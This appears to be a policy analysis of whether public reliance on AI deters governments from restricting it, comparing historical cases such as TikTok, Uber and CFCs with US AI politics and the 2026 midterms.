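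The block also caused voters little inconvenience because ChatGPT was new. An Italian who had used it a few times in March 2023 could easily go back to a search engine in April. This fits Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology is easier to control early on. The Italian case therefore can't show how people would react now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2026 that a month without AI tools would cost American users about $14 billion. An elected official who ordered such a block today would face much more political risk than the Garante did.

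### Whether users' objections ended any of the orders

There is no good evidence that users' reliance directly led governments to restore access. OpenAI met the Garante's conditions and Anthropic made security commitments to the US government, both to get their customers back. Users' reliance may still have mattered indirectly, because a popular product is worth more to its owner, which gives the owner more reason to accept conditions. Dependence can thus strengthen a government that is willing to suspend access temporarily as leverage.

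In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, the government threatened to withdraw business to get fewer limits on AI. It later partly returned to Anthropic, more because of what federal agencies wanted than because of any public campaign.

Users might have objected more if the orders had lasted longer. Both public suspensions ended within a month, which gave people little time to organize. In Italy, the Garante told the public in less than two weeks how ChatGPT could return. A ban with no end date would give users much more reason to protest.

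Evasion may also have kept the Italian protest small. Someone who can reach ChatGPT again by installing a VPN has little reason to march or change her vote. A block that is easy to evade could therefore be easier for a government to defend politically, but it would also do less to reduce any danger. If officials stopped the evasion, the people who had been getting around the block would feel its full effect for the first time.

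## How popular technologies fared when governments tried to limit them

Italy's block on ChatGPT and the suspension of Fable 5 each ended within a month. Governments have spent years trying to limit other popular technologies, with very different results. Americans still have TikTok, New York needed two attempts to cap its Uber cars, and factories have almost stopped making the chemicals that once cooled most refrigerators. These few well-known cases can test whether the number of users decides the outcome, as the claim about AI implies, but they can't show how often limits succeed.

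### How a TikTok ban became a sale

TikTok is a short-video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. American officials worried that China's government could use it to collect Americans' data or shape what they watched. In August 2020, President Trump ordered a ban within 45 days unless ByteDance sold the app to an American company. Two federal courts struck down the order, according to *Tracking Donald Trump's complete position change on banning TikTok in the US* (2025) by Sherman, Asiedu and Putterman.

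Congress took up a bill to restrict TikTok in 2024. TikTok showed its users a message urging them to call their representatives, and callers flooded congressional offices. The House committee handling the bill approved it 50 to 0 the same day, and President Biden signed it in April. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app starting January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance had sold TikTok's American business.

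In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before that deadline. The justices acknowledged that TikTok offered more than 170 million Americans a "distinctive and expansive outlet for expression", but ruled that Congress could still require a sale on national security grounds (Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*). Elected politicians and judges had now approved a limit on an app that about half the country used.

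The US government then didn't enforce the TikTok ban. Biden left enforcement to Trump, who was about to return to office. TikTok went offline for about 12 hours, came back after Trump promised a delay, and thanked him in a message to users. On his first day back in office, Trump postponed enforcement by 75 days, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. More postponements followed, and the last moved the deadline to January 23, 2026, as Chain Store Age reported. Some Democrats also wanted more time. The Hill's *Support for TikTok ban plunged over past 2 years* describes a bill, backed by three Democratic senators, that would have extended the deadline to October 2025.

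The sale of TikTok's American business closed a day before the final deadline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the software company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, took 45% of a new American company, while ByteDance kept nearly 20%. The new company licenses ByteDance's algorithm for choosing videos and retrains it on American data. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year.

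ByteDance's owners therefore probably lost a lot of money, while TikTok's users, who numbered more than 200 million by then (Huamani, 2026), lost access to the app for half a day. The government got a change of ownership but not a clean break, since ByteDance still has a stake and supplies the algorithm.

### How much TikTok's users had to do with it

Public support for a TikTok ban fell over the same period. *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (McClain, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,123 adults from February and March 2025. The table compares its results with Pew's from spring 2023. The figures for support by party come from The Hill.

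| | Spring 2023 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults who supported a ban | 50% | 34% |
| Republicans | 60% | 39% |
| Democrats | 43% | 30% |
| All adults who saw TikTok as a security threat | 59% | 49% |
| Republicans | 70% | 54% |
| Democrats | 53% | 46% |

In 2025, 12% of TikTok users supported banning the app, compared with 45% of non-users. That 33-point gap is much larger than any difference between AI users and non-users over regulation, probably because the TikTok question was about taking the app away. The gap does not establish that gaining users protected TikTok from a ban.

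But growth in users explains very little of the fall in support for a ban. About a third of American adults used TikTok in 2023, and *TikTok use grows as ban support falls* reports a more recent figure of 37%. If another 4% of adults joined and adopted existing users' views, overall support would fall by just over one point (0.04 × 33). It fell by 16 points. Support also dropped among people who didn't use TikTok.

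A declining sense of danger explains more of the fall in support for banning TikTok. The share of Republicans who saw the app as a security threat fell by 16 percentage points, and their support for a ban fell by 21. Among Democrats, the falls were 7 and 13 points. The surveys can't show which opinion changed first, and some people may have stopped supporting the ban before deciding that the threat was exaggerated. However, the government had published little evidence that China had used the app against Americans, and in 2025, 61% of the ban's opponents gave a lack of evidence as a major reason for their view.

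Party leaders also changed sides. In March 2024 Trump said that a TikTok ban would help Facebook, and he joined the app that June. Republican voters may have followed him, but his reversal came too late to explain most of the decline in support for a ban. Support had already fallen to 38% in Pew's autumn 2023 survey and was 32% in summer 2024, so two-thirds of the fall up to that point came before Trump opposed a ban.

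Officials were backing away from the TikTok law that Congress had passed, even though the public had never turned decisively against it. *A lot of Democrats might agree with Trump about TikTok* (Soler and Schaffner, 2025) reports a large survey from before the 2024 election in which 54% favored banning TikTok unless China sold it to an American company, and 46% were opposed. Pew let respondents say they weren't sure, and a third of them did in 2025. Of those who gave an opinion, 52% supported a ban.

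Politicians may still have feared TikTok's users more than its critics, since users were more likely to notice losing the app than critics were to notice losing a ban. In September 2024 Trump told people who wanted to save TikTok to vote for him. Public Notice's *How TikTok is burnishing Trump's strongman image* quotes him crediting the app with winning him young voters, a group he had lost. Soler and Schaffner found that views on a TikTok ban barely affected how people voted. But politicians who believe that users will punish them may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

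Trump also had reasons to change his mind that didn't depend on how many people used TikTok. A ban would have cut him off from his 14.8 million followers there. Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor, held a stake in ByteDance worth about $21 billion, though Trump said the two had not discussed TikTok. Soler and Schaffner think Trump's alliances with wealthy people in technology explain the reversal better than any electoral strategy.

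In *What the TikTok saga teaches us about platform power in politics* (Good Authority, 2025), Henry Farrell saw the shutdown and return as an example of the platform power that Culpepper and Thelen describe. That reading fits January 2025 better than March 2024, when TikTok's users jammed the phone lines but the committee voted against them unanimously. TikTok's popularity didn't stop the law, though it probably helps explain why no president was willing to turn the app off.

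The reasons people gave for opposing a TikTok ban also make dependence look less important. Among opponents, 74% cited free speech as a major reason, and users and non-users cited it equally often. Fewer than half cited harm to people who earn money on TikTok, the clearest example of instrumental dependence.

### Uber and its riders

In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed restricting the growth of ride-hailing fleets for about a year while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders either no cars or a 25-minute wait, which Uber said would result from his plan. Riders could email the mayor and the City Council from that view. The city dropped the plan within a week.

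In August 2018 the New York City Council froze most new licenses for ride-hailing cars, and the city later extended the freeze. Uber campaigned against this plan too. New Yorkers were taking several times as many Uber rides as in 2015, so if public dependence determined whether such limits passed, the 2018 attempt should have been harder than the one in 2015.

Uber's 2015 campaign had worked by making a limit on growth look like a withdrawal of existing service. Since then, the harm had become easier to see, because about 80,000 app-based cars were on the streets, drivers' earnings had fallen, and several drivers with money troubles had died by suicide. Drivers had also organized, so the council now had a group that would welcome a limit as well as one that would oppose it. The freeze on new licenses did little to inconvenience riders, since every car that already had a license could stay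 on the road.

In September 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's license, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. More than 850,000 people signed Uber's petition against the decision. But the company could keep operating while it appealed, so its 3.5 million London customers never lost the service. In 2018 a court gave Uber a 15-month license on stricter conditions, after the company accepted that the refusal had been justified.

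London's transport authority again refused to renew Uber's license in 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had used other drivers' accounts to carry passengers on at least 14,000 trips. A court restored the license in 2020. London never removed Uber and may never have wanted to. Like Italy's block on ChatGPT, the threat gave a popular company a strong reason to accept safety requirements.

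Uber's clearest defeat by voters came in Austin, Texas. In May 2016, Uber and its rival Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace city rules that included fingerprint checks for drivers. They lost 56% to 44% and left the city within days. Smaller ride services soon moved in. A year later, the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules and both companies returned.

In California, by contrast, about 59% of voters approved a measure in November 2020 that let Uber and similar companies avoid treating drivers as employees. Another article by Farrell, published in Good Authority that year, described riders' loyalty as Uber's secret political weapon in the fight over drivers' employment rights. But the companies had spent around $200 million on the campaign, so the result doesn't show how much of their success came from loyalty and how much from advertising.

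### Australia's age limit for social media

Australia set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on social media, which most Australians use every day. By mid-2024, both main parties, state premiers and several media outlets supported the age limit (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25*). The lower house passed the bill 102 to 13, according to International Business Times' *Australia's Lower House Passes Bill To Ban Social Media For Children*. Since December 10, 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, but children and parents face no penalties.

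Most Australian adults support the country's limit on children's use of social media. Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* found 79% in favor in the week the limit took effect, and Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) found 82% in favor the following spring. Support was lower among adults who used social media every day (79%) than among those who used it less often (90%), but the limit didn't apply to adults' own accounts.

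Parents' support for limiting children's social media seems to depend on whether their own children already use it. Xinhua's *Parents back Australia's under-16 social media ban despite daily use* (2026) reports that 88% of 726 Western Australian parents with children aged 8 or younger supported the ban. Among parents of children aged 10 to 15, many of whom already had accounts, support was about 68% both before the ban and three months after it, according to *Early days, early insights* (2026) by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. The two surveys differed in other ways, but Pew Research Center also found more support among parents of younger children. Loss aversion predicts this pattern, since a six-year-old usually has no account to lose.

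The people who did lose something objected more. Dudley-Nicholson's *More young people like social media ban than oppose it* reports that more than half of the children directly affected by Australia's age limit for social media opposed it, though these children can't vote. Some may be changing their minds, since children's support was 38% before the limit and 43% after, according to Biometric Update's *FOSI reports suggest support growing for Australia's social media age minimum*.

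Compliance with Australia's social media ban has been poor. The eSafety Commissioner found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months. Use with or without an account fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*. Half of the children who kept an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age.

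In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over 16. If the law had worked, social media use should have jumped at 16, but they found no clear jump. They designed the study to detect a very large difference, with daily use at 90% on one side of the age limit and 45% on the other, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Daily use did fall from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

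The government responded by tightening the law. In September 2026 it doubled the maximum fine to A$99 million (Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*). In November Parliament also gave platforms a broader duty to protect users, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue (Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026)). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it removed more than 1.5 million underage accounts in the first year, though one child can have several (The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*).

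Weak enforcement makes the steady support harder to interpret. About 65% of children told the eSafety Commissioner that the limit had not affected them, so most families don't yet know what losing social media would be like. Support could fall if the platforms start checking ages properly.

Support could also rise, because the limit seems to have reduced the social pressure to be online. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that people without it were missing out. Students in the TikTok and Instagram experiment wanted a lot of money to quit alone but would have paid for everyone to quit, so a limit that covers a whole age group may bother its members less than their use of the apps suggests.

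### Replacing Huawei equipment

Removing Huawei's equipment from American phone networks was slow and expensive, but almost no one campaigned against it. Officials feared that China could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. In March 2020 Congress passed a law to pay small, mostly rural carriers to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, and that December it set aside $1.9 billion for the work.

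In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which ran the program, approved 126 applications with costs of about $4.98 billion, or roughly $40 million each, but it had only enough money to cover about 40% of those costs. Some carriers warned that they would have to shrink their networks or leave the work unfinished. Congress authorized the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after passing the law.

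The biggest American carriers had far less to replace. A congressional committee had warned them about Huawei in 2012, before they built their newest networks, and they mostly bought from other suppliers. The commission's 2022 ban on approving new Huawei equipment also cost carriers little. This is close to a pure example of Collingridge's dilemma, because equipment that cost almost nothing to keep out cost billions of dollars to remove once it was installed.

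Replacing Huawei equipment was expensive but still politically feasible. Customers could keep their phones and numbers, and few of them knew who had made the equipment on their local tower. Carriers cared far more about getting more money than about keeping Huawei. When a technology is deep inside a system that people rely on, a government can pay to replace it without asking the public to give anything up.

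### The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

By the 1980s, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were hard to avoid. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and air conditioners, and to make foam and clean electronics. By one industry estimate, Americans owned well over $100 billion worth of equipment that depended on them.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. CFCs were easy to replace in aerosols because other propellants already existed, and a pump or a roll-on stick did the same job. The use of CFCs in refrigerators changed little until 1985, when British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

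In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Good substitutes didn't yet exist for every use, but DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could develop some within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty created that market, and governments tightened the schedule as substitutes arrived. Wealthy countries stopped nearly all production of new CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and got money to help them switch.

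The limits applied to the production of new CFCs, so a family could keep its old refrigerator until it wore out, then buy one that worked just as well. People were less cooperative when their existing equipment needed a fresh supply. Car air conditioners leaked, refills became expensive, and in the mid-1990s smugglers brought large amounts of CFCs into the United States.

Some of the substitutes still damaged the ozone layer a little, and many were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments later agreed to limit them too. But countries have now phased out almost all of the chemicals the treaty first covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

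### What the outcomes had in common

| | Users | Substitutes | Who bore the loss | Visible harm | Use affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Over 170 million Americans | Good for viewers, worse for creators | ByteDance's owners | Little | Existing | Sale, after a year of delays |
| Uber in New York | Millions of riders | Taxis, subways and licensed Uber cars | Uber and would-be drivers | Traffic and drivers' hardship | Future | Plan dropped in 2015, freeze passed in 2018 |
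| Uber in London | 3.5 million riders | Taxis and smaller apps | Uber | Safety failures | Existing | Stricter conditions |
| Australia's age limit | Most children aged 10 to 15 | Messaging, games, viewing without an account | Under-16s | Widely believed, but disputed by researchers | Existing and future | Popular but poorly enforced |
| Huawei equipment | Customers of small carriers | Other suppliers, at a high price | Carriers and taxpayers | None that customers noticed | Existing and future | Slow removal |
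| CFCs | Nearly everyone | Improved once limits were coming | Mainly manufacturers | The ozone hole | Mostly future | Almost complete phase-out |

A technology's number of users poorly predicted whether governments succeeded in limiting it. Of these technologies, CFCs had the most users and the most complete phase-out. Uber had more riders in New York when it lost its fight against limits than when it won.

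Governments usually succeeded in limiting a popular technology when users could keep what they had or switch to something almost as good. They were most reluctant to impose a limit when people would suddenly lose a service, as TikTok's users would have. Austin is a partial exception. Its voters chose to keep the city's ride-hailing rules even though Uber and Lyft threatened to leave, but other ride services were available within weeks.

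Visible harm helped build support for restrictions in New York and after the discovery of the ozone hole, but Congress acted against Huawei without it. Security officials had persuaded politicians that Huawei was dangerous, and the restrictions didn't affect ordinary people in ways they would notice. Officials had also persuaded politicians that TikTok was dangerous, but support for a ban weakened when enforcing it meant shutting off the app.

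None of these governments permanently deprived most adult voters of a valued product that had no good substitute. Officials nearly always had a less painful option and took it, so the cases don't show whether such a limit is possible.

The companies' nationality also complicates the comparison with AI. Huawei and ByteDance are Chinese, and most of the platforms that Australia restricted are American, so politicians could tell voters that foreigners would bear the loss. American politicians couldn't say that about restricting OpenAI or Anthropic, though European ones could.

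### Which of these conditions hold for AI

A pause in AI development has some of the features that made limits easier. Like New York's freeze, it would restrict growth but let existing users keep what they had. People could use today's AI systems in place of the ones that companies didn't build. Withdrawing every chatbot would be much harder than any of the limits above, because a search engine can't do most of what people now use chatbots for.

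A pause in AI development would delay products that many people and firms are looking forward to, which the limits on CFCs did not. DuPont could also make money from replacements for CFCs. An AI company in a pause could keep selling its current models, but it would have no obvious new product to make up for the one it had given up, so it would have more reason to fight the limit than DuPont did. Safety requirements are closer to the ozone case, since a company that found a way to meet them could sell the result.

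The catastrophe that worries supporters of a pause hasn't happened, so it is also less visible than the ozone hole. It is more like the danger from TikTok, which fewer people believed in as the years passed without an incident. Harm to children from companion chatbots is easier to see, and an age limit would not restrict adults. Australia's experience suggests that such a limit could win broad support even where most voters use chatbots every day, but would be harder to enforce than to pass.

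Firms and government offices that have built their work around AI are more like the rural carriers. If a safer system existed, a government could pay them to switch from a dangerous one. The Huawei program suggests that the government should expect this to cost more than twice its first budget, and that it would cost least to act before anyone has installed the system.

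## What governments, voters and companies did, and the reasons they gave

In 2025 and 2026 the US government mostly refused to limit AI development, as the claim about dependence predicts. According to that claim, officials refuse because they fear people who can't do without AI. But most American voters who took a side wanted more limits, and the officials who refused gave other reasons.

### What officials said

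In September 2026, President Trump could have limited AI development with the consent of most of the companies a limit would bind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned on September 12 that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked the industry to slow down jointly and accept outside scrutiny. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive indicated that they agreed.

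Trump refused the next day, mainly because of China. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that some regulation might be needed but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were predicting things that wouldn't happen. He also called the companies' concerns a hoax. According to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, he wrote in a social media post that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and that more guardrails could make the country lose its lead.

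Trump later talked more about money. In a speech to the United Nations on September 22, he said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution (RedState, *Trump*, 2026). On November 6, three days after the midterm elections, he promised to help states that wanted to become rich from AI (Hindustan Times, *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*).

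David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, relied more on economic arguments. In November 2025 he said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards" (Asianet Newsable). Six months later he granted in a post that polls might show AI was unpopular, but said that economic growth was popular and that stopping progress in AI would be like halting the US economy (Fortune, 2026). He also warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race to China (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). By June he was comparing fear of AI to a moral panic and saying there was little evidence of an imminent catastrophe, although he called Anthropic's Mythos model a serious cybersecurity concern (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race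 to China*).

When Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks replied that a company worried about its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals.

Members of Congress said less about why they had not acted. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, blamed Republicans for failing to protect the public. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who had received help from an industry-funded group, said he had concerns about AI but wanted federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness".

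| Reason for rejecting or putting off limits | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| America must stay ahead of China | Trump, Sacks |
| Limits would cost growth or wealth | Trump, Sacks |
| The danger is exaggerated | Trump, Sacks |
| Existing law is enough | Trump |
| Companies should take responsibility themselves | Johnson, Sacks |
| People who want limits have selfish motives | Trump, Sacks |
| People rely on AI products | None of them |

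Officials don't always give their real reasons. A politician is unlikely to admit opposing a rule because a donor asked him to, so the table doesn't rule out industry pressure. But he would have no such reason to hide concern for AI users, since "They want to take away your ChatGPT" would be an appealing election-year line against supporters of limits. Trump instead defended AI on grounds that he and Sacks had to persuade a skeptical public to accept.

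His record also makes fear of users an unlikely explanation. He revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, when fewer people used AI than do now. In June 2026 he signed an order leaving companies to decide whether the government would review their new models. That same month, for security reasons, his administration issued the order that took Fable 5 away from its users, though it was unwilling to slow AI development in general.

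The Trump administration probably wouldn't have restricted AI even if people hadn't depended on it. The fifth step of the claim assumes that the government would have.

### How much the economy relies on AI

Sacks's argument about growth concerns dependence on spending and share prices rather than on chatbots. He said AI had accounted for 75% of economic growth in the first quarter of 2026. Even if he was right, the economy would have grown without AI, at a quarter of the rate. Such figures also usually leave out imports.

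*This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) describes estimates that AI spending produced 39% or even 92% of American growth in 2025. Trump and his advisers used these estimates to argue that regulation must not get in AI's way. Economists at Goldman Sachs later took account of imports and put the contribution of AI spending at "basically zero". If an American company buys $100 of chips made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but so do imports, which economists subtract when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), so the purchase adds nothing to GDP directly.

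In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centers. He found that by the third quarter of 2026, companies were spending 1.3% of GDP more on data centers and their equipment than the earlier trend implied. He assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went to imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP spent on domestic production. The model's estimate of the boom's effect on GDP was also about 0.3%.

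Rising share prices added about as much again, because people who own shares feel richer and spend more. Together, the building and the rise in share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6%, or about $190 billion in a $31 trillion economy, and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points. Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gain from people using AI, which he thinks is still small.

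The same model implies that if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. That would hurt, but it would be "nothing resembling a recession". Furman stresses that this is only one model, and others are gloomier. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* puts the boost to growth from AI investment and share prices at more than a percentage point. According to Forbes' *Pravi razlog zbog kojeg Trump snažno gura razvoj umjetne inteligencije* (2026), the ratings agency Fitch described a scenario in which American shares fall by about 35% in six months and GDP shrinks by about 1.5% the next year, though Fitch didn't consider this the most likely outcome. The same article suggests that Trump may be pushing AI so hard because he doesn't want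 the boom to end while he is president.

The public is most exposed to AI through household savings. By Jason Furman's count, seven companies whose value has risen with the AI boom account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Many savers own shares in these companies without having chosen them. In Krugman's *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026), Furman says nearly all of his own financial assets are in a single fund that aims to hold every company in the world.

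A 30% fall in the whole stock market would wipe out about $24 trillion, according to Eurasia Review's *Mysteries Of The AI Bubble*. Economists disagree about how much less people would spend as a result. The traditional estimate is 3 cents a year for each dollar lost, or $720 billion, which is more than 2% of GDP. Furman thinks the effect has been closer to 1 cent since the pandemic, or $240 billion. Which estimate is right could determine whether the economy goes into recession or just has a bad year.

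On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Among other things, investors worried about how much AI companies were borrowing and that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centers. Voters had approved limits that same week. After the drop, the Democrats continued preparing bills to regulate AI.

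People who rely on AI economically may not use AI products, and different limits threaten the two kinds of reliance. A pause in AI development would let a student keep using an existing chatbot. But it could cut the pension of a retired teacher who has never used one, if the pension is invested in AI shares, because their price depends on products that companies haven't built yet.

Officials act on what they believe about the economy. A president who believed Sacks would have the same reason to refuse a pause even if Furman is right and the United States depends on the AI boom much less than Sacks said. A government could reduce the risk by pausing only the training of stronger models, since companies would still need data centers to serve existing customers. Nobody knows how far share prices would fall in that case.

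### What voters did in the midterms

The elections of November 3, 2026, were the first national elections in which AI was a big issue, mostly because of data centers. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers, which count differently, report up to 44 successful measures, about half of them in Ohio.

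In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on local moratoriums, 77% of them for restriction, but each measure drew fewer than 6,000 votes on average. Many of the measures are also milder than a ban. Some apply only to data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, some last only 180 days, and some just advise officials. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review expects existing data centers to earn higher rents because they will face less competition.

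Data centers were also an issue in races for Congress and governor. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, 33% called them a major factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won by about five points (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

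Texas shows how quickly officials can move when they think voters want a limit. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026, as opposition grew, he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause was "in name only", promised an immediate moratorium on construction and beat him. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a forecast that Texas will account for about a quarter of the American data center capacity due to open by 2030. Her moratorium would therefore matter nationally if it went ahead, though builders might move their projects to other states.

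The results don't prove that data centers decided these races. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. People who have already chosen a candidate may also name whatever that candidate talked about as a reason. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a national moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans, but it is hard to tell whether that position helped them without knowing how many candidates supported one and lost.

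Better evidence comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). People who opposed local data centers were more likely to say they would vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for their party, ideology and background. But supporting Democrats could still have led people to oppose data centers, since Democratic candidates were telling their supporters to oppose them.

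The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that in its February and March survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. By the August survey, opposition had risen to 65%.

### What data centers can and can't tell us about AI

Votes against data centers only partly reflect opposition to AI. In the August survey, 28% of people asked to explain their opposition mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry. Someone who opposes a data center because of her electricity bill might support building it in another state.

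Even so, data centers are a fair test of one part of the claim about dependence. Chatbots run in them, so if relying on AI made people protective of everything it depends on, heavy users should have been less opposed to data centers than other people were. Annenberg's summer survey found that they were about as opposed as everyone else. Most probably never connected a local data center with the chatbot on their phone or thought that blocking one would affect the other, and in the short run it wouldn't. If limits spread until AI became slower or more expensive, users might see the connection and change their minds.

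People who vote are also more likely to support AI regulation than people who don't. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) surveyed 2,840 registered voters and used voting records to check who had voted in 2024. Among those who had voted in the general election, 59% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. Among those who had voted in a primary, 71% did. A member of Congress who listens mainly to reliable voters will therefore hear more support for limits than a national poll would suggest.

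Age could explain some of this gap, since older people vote more and use AI less. But that also weakens the claim, because if the people most likely to depend on AI are the least likely to vote, their dependence gives them less power over officials.

So the fourth step worked in 2026, in that public opinion reached officials. But the public mostly wanted AI restricted, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

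### What the industry's money bought

Companies that fear a rule can ask their users to fight it, as Uber and TikTok did. Much of the AI industry's political effort in 2026 instead went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks both received AI money. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and got half of its donations from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

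| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's record looks better than it was because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. *Wired* found that the group lost most of its competitive races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In South Carolina, two committees on its side spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*).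 Republicans in general did very badly that year, so her defeat doesn't show that industry money hurt her.

Leading the Future's biggest success was the defeat of Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Money may not have decided the race, since the side that supported Bores spent almost twice as much, but politicians elsewhere might still conclude that writing such a law is dangerous. The victory also cost the group donations. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, and the group's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again.

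Two other supporters of AI regulation, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. They had written major AI laws in California and Colorado, respectively.

The industry's advertising suggests that its strategists didn't expect voters to rally around AI. Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million, ran one of its first ads for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. The ad never mentioned AI directly and talked instead about "promoting American technology investment" and beating China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). If the strategists had expected users to defend their chatbots at the polls, they would probably have mentioned chatbots.

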